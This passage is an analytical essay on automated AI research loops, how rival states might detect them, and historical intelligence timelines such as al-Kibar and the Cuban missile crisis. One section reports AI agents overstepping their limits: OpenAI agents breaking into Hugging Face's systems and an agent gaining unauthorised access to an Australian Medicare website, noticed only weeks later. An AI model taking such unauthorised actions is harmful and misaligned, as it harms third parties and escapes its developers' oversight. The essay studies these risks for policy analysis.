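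Cunningham and colleagues cite sources for the view that a shortage of high-quality data could hold back AI capabilities, including an essay on automating software engineering that Erdil and Barnett wrote with Besiroglu. They also cite Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, but Ho and others argue that most of this progress lets models get more out of the data they have. Erdil and Barnett also doubt that software alone could carry a loop beyond one order of magnitude. Even if they are right, a loop could still reach that limit quickly. In the faster of the two earlier examples of successive doublings, software becomes ten times better in about a month.

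Laboratory work and weapons tests take a minimum amount of time, however clever the researcher is. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated an agent that makes discoveries by choosing hypotheses and testing them. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital version and 100 in the physical one. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units in the digital version and 902 in the physical one. Most of that gap comes from the test lengths Luuk chose, so the simulation doesn't measure how long real tests take. It does show that an agent with better judgment runs fewer wasted tests but still has to wait for the useful ones to finish.

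Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. Slow physical tests would therefore do little to slow the loop. They would matter more afterwards, when a state tried to turn its lead in AI into new weapons, though a cyberattack might not require such tests.

### Automation at the laboratories

The leading companies have published several measures of how much of their own research AI systems do.

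Anthropic tracks the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead", meaning they complete the work with only high-level human supervision. This share reached 26 per cent in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March according to Chan and colleagues, or from less than 1 per cent in February according to Anthropic's September post. The two starting figures are compatible, and either way the rise took about half a year. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is not an independent measurement.

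From January 2025 to May 2026, the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI systems wrote rose from low single digits to more than 80 per cent. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of AI agents' running time for each human workday by mid-August 2026. They point out that such figures can't be converted into effective research labour or into r. An agent that runs all night may produce one useful result or none. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress either. In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect, each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but staff estimated that Claude made them only about four times as productive.

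Other measures of productivity are lower still. In an early 2026 survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's 2025 experiment with experienced software developers found that AI tools made them slower. People may therefore misjudge their own speed-up, although self-reported gains have risen.

AI systems have also improved at choosing what to do next in research. In a comparison Anthropic published, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

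### Is the loop already accelerating?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether current AI systems improve research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × gain in capability from better software > 1

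They set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Epoch AI's data suggest a value of about 6.5 for the last quantity. The middle quantity then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes them four times as productive, their productivity has risen by about 9 per cent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Meeting the condition would have required a rise of about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but appear to be strengthening.

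The fourfold figure is very likely too high, which makes that conclusion safer. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and the threshold depends heavily on the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. If that is right and research effort still triples, the returns are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculated. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold again. It is plausible that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but one better measurement could change that conclusion.

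### Why task length is a different clock

METR's best-known measure is the length of the tasks that an AI model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs for them. Chan and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. METR's longest tasks take a person only about 16 hours, so METR can't reliably measure the newest models.

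These figures are close to the 4.5 months in which software efficiency doubles, but they measure how long a task a model can finish. Doubling software efficiency halves the computing power a developer needs to get the same capability, while a model whose task length doubles may be no faster or cheaper to run. Ord compares task length to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a model makes half as many mistakes per hour, it can work about twice as long before something goes wrong. As its mistakes approached zero, its task length would approach infinity, although the model might think no faster and still lack abilities that METR's tasks don't test.

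The length of the tasks AI systems can complete also depends on chips. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while Cunningham and colleagues calculate that software efficiency has grown about threefold a year. On those figures, a developer who had to rely on software alone, as most projections of a loop assume, would lose more than half of the combined growth. Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend in task length to projects of several months by mid-2028. The trend is more useful for estimating when AI systems could take over research than for estimating how fast a loop would run after that.

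### From weeks to months or years

The table uses the growth law to show how much some of these frictions could matter. It gives the time six doublings of software would take, with the same starting rates and exponents as in the earlier examples. The middle row uses Li and colleagues' equation with a three-month delay, and assumes the research workforce did not grow in the three months before the loop began. In the bottom row, a shortage of experiments holds research effort at its starting level.

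| What limits the loop | Fast start | Slow start |
|---|---|---|
| Only the difficulty of finding ideas | 39 days | 13 months |
| Three months before each improvement helps research | 7 months | 2 years |
| No growth in research effort | More than 3 years | 35 years |

A three-month delay matters most to a fast loop, making the fast start more than five times as long while nearly doubling the slow one. Three months is a pessimistic figure for the developer, because fine-tuning and better tools would reach the research workforce sooner.

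A strict shortage of experiments would turn weeks into years. The fast start probably couldn't happen, because a million extra researchers would not produce the initial jump it assumes. Progress would then depend on new chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, so this loop would still be faster than the bottom row, which assumes no new chips.

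The developers could measure how much the need to run experiments limits their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

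## How long it takes to detect a foreign programme

How soon a rival state detects a research loop depends on which of the loop's effects outsiders can see and on what spies can learn about the rest. Even an observer with perfect information would need time to tell whether progress was speeding up.

### What an outsider can see

Large AI projects are physically hard to hide. Satellites can photograph a data centre during construction, and grid operators have to plan for its power supply. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so very large orders are hard to keep secret. Job advertisements and the moves of well-known researchers show who is hiring. In his essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold says the MAIM proposal relies mainly on tracking computing power, chips and data centres. He thinks governments should track talent and energy as well.

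Someone with all this information would know roughly how large a project was, but not what it was doing. A company decides internally how to divide its chips between customers, training runs and research, and how much of the research to leave to AI systems. New algorithms exist only as files and knowledge in people's heads. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest systems internally first, and substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it.

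Companies currently choose to publish some of this information. For example, any foreign government can read Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude leads. But Chan and colleagues describe this voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven, and a company that feared sabotage could stop reporting.

### Why a switch to automated research may not show

A company that sells access to its models already owns most of what it needs for automated research. Running an AI researcher is the same kind of computation as answering a customer, because in both cases a trained model reads text and produces more of it. The company can therefore move chips from customers to research without changing its buildings, hardware or electricity supply.

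A developer may not have to divert much computing capacity from its customers to automated research. On the figures Chan and colleagues used for OpenAI, ten thousand AI researchers working around the clock would need only 0.15 per cent of the tokens the company can generate, or 1.5 per cent if the estimate of its capacity is ten times too high. Customer demand presumably varies by more than that from day to day.

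The AI researchers would also need chips for experiments, but they could take over the computing that human researchers already use for this, which would require no new buildings. OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments in 2024, according to the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier.

A bigger switch might be visible from outside. If a company took a third of its chips away from paying customers, those customers would probably notice higher prices, tighter usage limits or slower answers, and a foreign government could detect these changes by being a customer. However, a chip shortage or a popular new product would have the same effects. Hiring might also fall once AI systems did the research, but the company could keep recruiting people to check the systems' work.

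The fastest loops in the projections would also be the hardest to see from outside, because they rely on better software alone and need no new hardware. If a shortage of experiments slows the loop, the developer needs more chips and eventually new data centres, which take years to build and can be seen by satellite. A rival would then have more time to detect the programme and more to look at.

### Arnold's observability argument

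Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM requires the United States and China to observe each other's AI projects more reliably than either of them can. One reason is that hardware is a poor guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less and needed much less infrastructure than the leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed to be surprised. An intelligence service that counted only chips would have underestimated DeepSeek. Secrecy was only part of the problem, because DeepSeek had published a technical report on R1's underlying model a few weeks earlier.

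Poor observation can cause false alarms and missed warnings. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is racing ahead and sabotages Chinese projects, but the chips were only for a national cloud computing service. In his example of a missed warning, American spies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory has adopted a powerful new model design. A state that believes a missed warning would let its rival dominate it permanently may prefer to attack on weak evidence, and the rival, knowing this, may be tempted to attack first.

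Arnold also doubts that intelligence services could keep up. MAIM assumes a period in which a rival's progress is visible but not yet decisive, and a sudden breakthrough could end that period before anyone clearly understood that progress. He is thinking partly of takeoffs that last days or less. His argument is weaker against modern projections of months or years, but it applies to the faster ones.

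There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States, some spread over several sites, and more in Europe. This is probably his weakest point, because a fully automated loop needs an advanced model and a great many chips, and only a few companies have both. An intelligence service can't tell from the visible signs whether a company has automated its research, but it can use them to decide where to send its spies.

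Sending agents to monitor a rival's progress is risky because they can also steal the research, and the rival can't easily tell the difference. Arnold expects both sides to respond with more secrecy and perhaps with false information that makes them look less advanced than they are. MAIM gives them a reason to do this, since a state that appears to be behind is less likely to be attacked.

### What spies could find out

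The main reply to Arnold is that a rival can steal the information it can't see from outside. Delaney expects China to follow technical work inside American AI projects closely, because American security probably won't be good enough to prevent it. Arnold agrees that security is poor, calling it "shockingly lax" even at the largest laboratories. A spy who could read a company's internal messages, or its records of how it uses its chips, might learn about full automation within days.

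The United States would probably take longer to detect a Chinese loop than China would take to detect an American one. In the essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold describes Chinese companies as much harder to infiltrate, because they have close ties to the state and Chinese counterintelligence works under fewer legal restrictions. Many of these companies release their models openly, which lets outsiders test what a model can do but doesn't show how much of the research was automated or what the company has kept for itself.

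Delaney thinks China would notice in time, partly because he expects an intelligence explosion to take months to years. He recognises that a large, unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models can lead to superintelligence, so the government might obtain the right documents but underrate their importance.

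Espionage may also stop working when a state needs it most. Arnold sees some signs that American companies are taking security more seriously, and a company about to automate its research would have a strong reason to tighten security further. A government that relied on one well-placed source could stop learning about the project in the same week that automated research began.

### Telling acceleration from steady progress

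Even a government whose spies reported every improvement on the day it happened would still have to work out whether progress was accelerating, because discoveries arrive irregularly. Three breakthroughs in a month could be the start of an intelligence explosion or could be luck.

Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. They assume that every improvement makes the software better by the same proportion and that the wait for the next one is random. The average wait stays the same if progress is steady, and shrinks by a constant factor with each improvement if progress is accelerating. The observer knows the starting pace and how strong the acceleration would be, records every wait from the beginning, and decides once, after n improvements. At an error level of 5 per cent, the chance of mistaking steady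 progress for acceleration is at most 5 per cent, and so is the chance of the opposite mistake.

Write ℓ for the amount by which each improvement raises the natural logarithm of the pace. After k improvements, the accelerating process differs from the steady one by kℓ. The evidence in a single wait grows roughly with the square of this difference. Adding up the squares over n waits gives about ℓ²n³/3, so the evidence builds up slowly at first and then very quickly. For small ℓ, the error reaches the chosen level when

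√(ℓ²n³/12) = z

where z is 1.645 for an error level of 5 per cent, from the standard normal distribution. Solving for n gives

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

As an example, take improvements of 10 per cent each, with the value of 0.39 for λ−β that Chan and colleagues used in their projection. Then ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1, or about 0.0372, and

n ≈ 3.19 × 8.98 ≈ 28.6

The observer needs about 29 improvements according to the formula, which is an approximation that is accurate when the improvements are very small. The exact calculation by Li and colleagues gives 30.

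To turn this into months, they use the same starting pace as before, a doubling in 4.5 months. The average wait for the first 10 per cent improvement is then 0.619 months, or about 19 days, and each later wait is on average 3.6 per cent shorter. The expected time until improvement n is

0.619 × (1 − 0.9635^n) / (1 − 0.9635) months

This gives 11.2 months for 29 improvements and 11.4 months for 30. As n grows without limit, the total approaches 17 months, the point at which this model reaches infinity. The ideal observer therefore recognises the acceleration about two-thirds of the way to that point, when the software is about 17 times better than at the start and research is moving three times as fast.

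The result depends heavily on the size of the improvements.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

An observer can see a trend early if progress comes from many small improvements, but remains unsure until the end if it comes from a few large ones. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research. "Time left" is the time until the equation reaches infinity, and a rival's lead could become irreversible before then.

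If software initially doubles in about 11 days, as in the fast start used earlier, everything happens twelve times as fast. The observer still needs 30 improvements of 10 per cent, but these arrive within about four weeks, leaving only two weeks.

The test assumes, however, that the loop starts smoothly. The eightfold jump in Forethought's median case would be much easier to recognise than a gradual acceleration. If the waits between improvements were random in the same way, an observer who knew the old pace and the size of the jump could identify it at the 5 per cent level after only three improvements, or about a week. The statistical limit therefore applies mostly to loops that begin close to the existing pace, which also leave a government the most time.

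Li and colleagues deliberately made the test favourable to the observer. If the starting pace is unknown, they expect that about 1.6 times as many improvements are needed, though they haven't proved this. In the 10 per cent example, that would mean about 45 improvements and nearly 14 months, leaving about three months. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would be enough. The test also doesn't cover an observer who doesn't know when the loop began, or one who repeats the calculation after every discovery and so has more chances to raise a false alarm.

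The actual start of a programme could be particularly hard to date. Delaney suggests that the United States could expand its computing capacity and training runs in small steps, so that no single step would prompt China to act.

Real observers also see improvements only indirectly, through papers, experiments and new models, some of which turn out to be worthless. Li and colleagues mention the 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an internal AI model, that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Three of them had to be removed a day later because of a sign error.

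A spy, however, may have information that the model leaves out. If a spy obtained a memo saying that AI systems now run all the research, a state whose trigger was full automation would no longer need the statistics, though it would still need them if its trigger was a change in the pace of progress. Like the paper's other figures, the 11 months in the example are an illustration, not an estimate of how long detection would take.

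### What developers learned late about their own systems

In 2026 OpenAI took between a week and two months to find out what some of its agents had done, even though a developer has far better access to its own systems than any foreign government does.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, according to Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026), so it knew about the intrusion at least four days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

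The second case took much longer to detect. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

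| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the website has a vulnerability | 88 |
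| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI took up to eight weeks to discover the access and another four to report it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this was "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI had also sent the report to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

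The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. Officials had rated the incident low-impact, and they might well have passed along a more alarming report faster. But the delay shows that a government can have information for days before anyone who could act on it finds out.

These lags don't measure how long a state would need to detect a research loop. OpenAI was searching for individual incidents in what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. The managers of a company that fully automated its research would know it had done so, because they would have made the decision, but they might not know what the AI systems then discovered or did. A spy who copies a developer's internal reports can't learn from them about an event the developer hasn't noticed, and the Medicare access went unnoticed for weeks. Stolen documents are therefore likely to be a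 better source on how a company organises its research than on what its newest systems can do.

### Two secret Soviet programmes

Governments have looked for secret foreign weapons programmes before, and how long it took depended greatly on the physical evidence.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust from the explosion. The US Air Force had organised such flights to look for this kind of evidence. After scientists analysed the samples, President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

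American intelligence had expected the Soviet bomb much later. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September 1949, reprinted in the agency's documentary history *Assessing the Soviet Threat* (1997), still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. That forecast was wrong by almost four years. The United States detected the test in less than a week, but a state that wanted to prevent a Soviet bomb, as MAIM would have states prevent superintelligence, would already have been too late when the aircraft took off.

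The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then expanded its programme behind Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also worked on vaccines and medicines. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The following year the United States publicly questioned whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the treaty, and Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

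Western governments began to understand the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then the treaty had been in force for more than 14 years. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Automated AI research resembles the biological programme more than the atomic test. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, just as the chips that serve customers can run automated AI researchers, and neither releases radioactive dust. In both cases, the best source is an insider. American AI companies would find it much harder than the Soviet state did to keep insiders quiet, since their employees can resign, join competitors and talk to journalists. A secret project under state control would be more like the Soviet programme. If one stayed hidden for only a tenth as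 long, it could reach the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' projection before any other government found out.

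## How long states take to assess, decide and act

A government that has found signs of a research loop still has to work out what they mean, choose a response and carry it out. In past crises this took anything from hours to years. Governments moved fastest when their leaders already agreed about the threat and had plans ready.

### Where the intelligence cycle loses time

Intelligence services usually describe their work as a cycle of five steps. Leaders say what they want to know (direction). Spies, satellites and listening stations gather material (collection), and technicians make it readable, for example by translating or decrypting it (processing). Analysts judge what it means (analysis), and the service delivers their conclusions to the people who need them (dissemination). The conclusions often raise new questions, which restart the cycle.

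Much of the delay can come before anyone asks for an assessment. In September 2002 Congress was debating military action over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, but American intelligence agencies had not produced a full joint assessment of those weapons since December 2000, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. They started a new one only after senators demanded it. Something similar could happen with AI if leaders think of it mainly as a commercial technology and never tell their intelligence agencies to look for automated research.

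*Blind over Cuba*, by Barrett and Holland, examines five weeks in 1962 when the United States cut back its reconnaissance flights over Cuba while the Soviet Union was secretly bringing in nuclear missiles. Officials feared the political consequences of losing a spy plane. A government might hold back its spies inside a foreign AI company for much the same reason.

Agencies can also hold material that they don't understand until they have later evidence. American agencies learned in 2001 that Syrian officials were dealing with North Korea's nuclear organisations. They understood older reports only after that, and those reports suggested that the dealings had begun in about 1997. Files stolen from an AI company could be far more numerous and harder to read, though AI might help to sort them.

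Intelligence reports are usually delivered quickly, but they can lose their caveats on the way. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* that the public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq left out doubts and dissents that were in the secret version.

### How long an estimate takes

Analysis has the best published figures of any step. A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative written judgment that American intelligence agencies give their government. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, which manages the estimates, outlines the questions and appoints someone to write a draft. Experts from each agency comment on the draft and then meet to settle their differences. Any agency that still disagrees can add a footnote. Other specialists normally review the result before the heads of the agencies approve it.

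Most of the times below come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The last comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*.

| Estimate | Time to produce |
|---|---|
| Soviet intentions in the Suez crisis, 1956 | A few hours |
| "Fast track" in the 1994 guidelines | 2 to 3 weeks |
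| "Normal track" in the 1994 guidelines | 4 to 8 weeks |
| "Long track" in the 1994 guidelines | 2 months or more |
| Typical in practice, according to the council's vice chairman | 3 to 6 months |
| Iran's nuclear programme, 2007 | 17 months |

In practice, estimates take longer than the guidelines suggest. The vice chairman told the committee that he would consider even 60 days very fast. The estimate on Iran took so long partly because the agencies had tightened their procedures after the failure over Iraq, and partly because new intelligence arrived in June 2007 and analysts had to re-examine their conclusions.

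The Suez estimate shows how much of this process a government can skip in an emergency. The Soviet Union had sent a threatening note to Britain and France after they joined Israel in attacking Egypt. The acting head of the CIA called in the heads of the other agencies, and they drafted the estimate in about half an hour. But the question was narrow, and they had all been following the Soviet Union for years. Whether a foreign company has automated its research is a more technical question, and the officials assessing it might know little about the subject.

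Leaders can also act without a formal estimate. The National Intelligence Council writes a growing number of shorter assessments for meetings of senior officials, according to the CIA's *Change and Continuity*. A single agency's report can reach the president even faster, but the Senate committee found that it may contain one analyst's opinion that no one equally expert has checked.

### What haste cost in 2002

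Work on the Iraq estimate began by 12 September 2002. The officer in charge sent out a draft on 23 September, held an all-day meeting on 25 September and sent out a second draft the next day. The agency heads approved the estimate on 1 October, at least 19 days after work began.

The council saved time by copying passages from earlier papers and skipping the review by outside experts. The vice chairman later argued that outsiders would only have added "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. The Senate committee concluded that the evidence did not support most of the major judgments, including the claims that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

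The analysts blamed the rush for some of the errors. One CIA analyst said that the statement about Iraq "vigorously" seeking uranium from Africa should have carried a caveat, and that the pace was one reason it didn't. Another would have preferred to write "we judge that" Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, rather than state it as fact. A Department of Energy analyst said the process normally took four to six months, and that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur".

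Most of the analysts nevertheless thought they would have reached the same basic conclusions with more time. The committee agreed that the deadline had not caused the fundamental flaws. A more important cause was the shared assumption that Iraq had the weapons, which led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as proof. The main effect of haste in this case was the omission of wording that would have told the government how uncertain its analysts were.

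A rushed assessment of an automated research loop would probably sound too certain. A slower one would be more careful, but several extra months would not help much if every analyst started from the same mistaken belief, for example that language models could never do research on their own.

### Why AI is harder to assess

In the Iraqi case, American agencies disagreed about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Some thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but the State Department's analysts doubted it. Engineers could at least compare the tubes' dimensions with those of a centrifuge. Inspecting chips would not reveal their purpose, because the same chips can serve customers or run automated AI researchers, so analysts would have to rely on documents or informants.

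Automation is also a matter of degree. Two agencies could agree on the share of a company's research that AI systems lead and still disagree about whether that research was fully automated, especially if people still approved the largest experiments. If a government had not defined beforehand what degree of automation would trigger a response, it would lose part of its warning time arguing about the definition.

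Few analysts can judge the technical evidence, such as whether a new training method described in a stolen memo matters. Most of the people best able to do so work for AI companies. A government can ask some of them for help, but each additional person makes a leak more likely. Some may also have a reason to exaggerate a foreign competitor's progress, for example to win government support for their own company.

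Intelligence services publish little about how they follow foreign AI. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) give a view from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They argue that neither the national laboratories nor the rest of the defence establishment works on AI at the scale needed to avoid strategic surprise. For decades, American scientists could use their own abilities to estimate what other countries might invent. That method may fail when AI systems can, with little effort, try thousands of approaches that no human has considered.

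Past trends can be just as misleading. Generous and his co-authors give the example of predicting the shapes of proteins. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. Within a few years, the AI system AlphaFold reached a level of accuracy that an analyst projecting this trend would not have expected until the 2070s.

Generous and colleagues conclude that the United States would have to run large numbers of AI researchers itself to find out what they would discover. Their own laboratory would probably receive some of the money for this, so they have a financial interest in that conclusion. Still, analysts who had never worked with such a system would probably struggle to judge a foreign one quickly.

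### From construction to destruction at al-Kibar

Israel destroyed a Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007, and the dates of all four stages of its response are unusually well documented. The case also resembles what MAIM describes, because one state disabled another's project before it could produce a weapon.

Syria began building a nuclear reactor in the desert near the Euphrates in about 2001, with North Korean help. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) gives American officials' account of how they found it. By 2003 they thought the two countries were probably working together on something nuclear, but they didn't know what or where. In 2005 they received reports of a project in eastern Syria, and analysts searching satellite images found a large building near al-Kibar, its exterior already finished. Syria had disguised the building's shape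 with thin walls and a false roof, and the analysts could see no cooling system or large power supply that would have identified it as a reactor.

The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel had never admitted to the 2007 air strike deep inside Syria* dates Israel's own suspicions to as early as 2004, after Israeli intelligence had failed to detect a nuclear programme in Libya. Israeli officials noticed the same building two years later.

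*The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), which draws on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, describes how Israel obtained the proof. In the first days of March 2007, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into the Vienna home of the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission and copied files from his computer, including about three dozen photographs taken inside the Syrian building. The Mossad's director showed the findings to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on 8 March. The building had been under construction for six years, but Israel assessed the decisive evidence in less than a week.

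Olmert promised to destroy the reactor as soon as possible. Once it was running, an attack could contaminate the Euphrates with radioactive material, so Israel had to strike before then, although it didn't know the exact date.

Israel told the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, on 18 April, and the Mossad's director took the photographs to Washington. President George W. Bush wanted his agencies to check them because everyone remembered the intelligence failure over Iraq. Specialists compared the photographs with satellite images and found that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. Nuclear experts at the Department of Energy also examined them. Finally, a CIA team assigned to challenge the conclusion that the building was a reactor decided that the only alternative was a fake reactor.

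When Bush met his advisers on 17 June, two months after the first Israeli briefing, the agencies were certain about the reactor. They had only "low confidence" that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had little direct evidence. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, could think of no other use for it, but his agency had found neither a plant for extracting plutonium nor anyone designing a warhead. An account quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, adds that Hayden stressed the missing evidence to discourage an attack. Bush later wrote that he had told Olmert he couldn't justify bombing a sovereign country unless his agencies said it had a weapons programme.

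American officials then debated how to respond. Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted a strike but had almost no support. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, feared a wider war, and other officials did not want a third American war in the Middle East. On 12 July Bush decided to send Syria an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under international supervision, and he told Olmert the next morning. Olmert thought Syria would use negotiations to delay until the reactor was running, and Israel prepared to attack alone.

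Israel took almost eight more weeks to strike. Its security cabinet met about six times over five weeks. Ehud Barak, the new defence minister, wanted to wait until the army was better prepared for Syrian retaliation, while Olmert suspected him of hoping to become prime minister before the strike. On 5 September the cabinet voted to strike. Eight aircraft took off shortly before midnight and destroyed the reactor before 1 a.m.

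The whole response took six months from the day Olmert saw the photographs, though the attack itself took less than a night. American officials believed the reactor had been weeks, or possibly months, from starting up. Both governments had the same photographs and agreed on what they showed, but they had different conditions for acting. Israel had held since its 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor that it would not let a hostile neighbour acquire nuclear weapons, so it considered the reactor sufficient reason to attack. Bush wanted evidence of the rest of the weapons programme, which his agencies never found.

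Israel also saved time by acting alone. Even after the strike, some prominent experts doubted that the building had been a reactor, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Al Kibar*, so a government that had to persuade allies first could have missed the deadline. The target was also much easier than most AI projects would be, because it was one remote building and destroying it ended the project.

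### Thirteen days, ten minutes and several years

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 moved much faster. An American spy plane photographed the Soviet missile sites on 14 October, and President Kennedy learned of them on 16 October. He announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October.

Kennedy had warned publicly in September that he would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba, so his government did not have to debate whether they mattered. The armed forces already had plans for air strikes and an invasion. The intelligence agencies also worked quickly. On 18 October John McCone, the CIA's director, asked them to assess three options by the next morning: accepting the missiles, blockading Cuba and attacking it, according to his *Memorandum by McCone, October 18*. The CIA's *Part II: Crisis, October 16–28*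 includes a special estimate, dated 19 October, of likely Soviet reactions.

On 20 October the agencies finished another estimate, which concluded that the Soviet Union would not use force to push its ships through a blockade. The National Security Council's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (1962) record that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, cited the estimate when he argued for a blockade. He admitted that a blockade would take a long time to work. Kennedy chose it anyway, because an air strike carried a greater risk of war.

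The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis, however, do not include the slower period that came before them. On 31 August, Kenneth Keating, a Republican senator, claimed that there might be Soviet rocket installations in Cuba. Many in Kennedy's cabinet dismissed such claims as partisan, according to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*. On 19 September, US intelligence agencies judged in an estimate that a Soviet missile base in Cuba was unlikely. Counted from Keating's first warning, the response took more than eight weeks, including over six before the government had the photographs.

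A nuclear launch decision could be faster still. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, or less if a submarine fires it from nearby. Officers need some of that time to confirm the warning and pass on orders. By common estimates, an American president would have about ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch before the warheads landed. Ten minutes could be enough only because satellites and radars constantly monitor for this one event, officers have already written the attack plans, and the president can give the order alone. No government is known to have a comparable system for AI. The signs of a research loop are so ambiguous that such a system might start a war over a false alarm.

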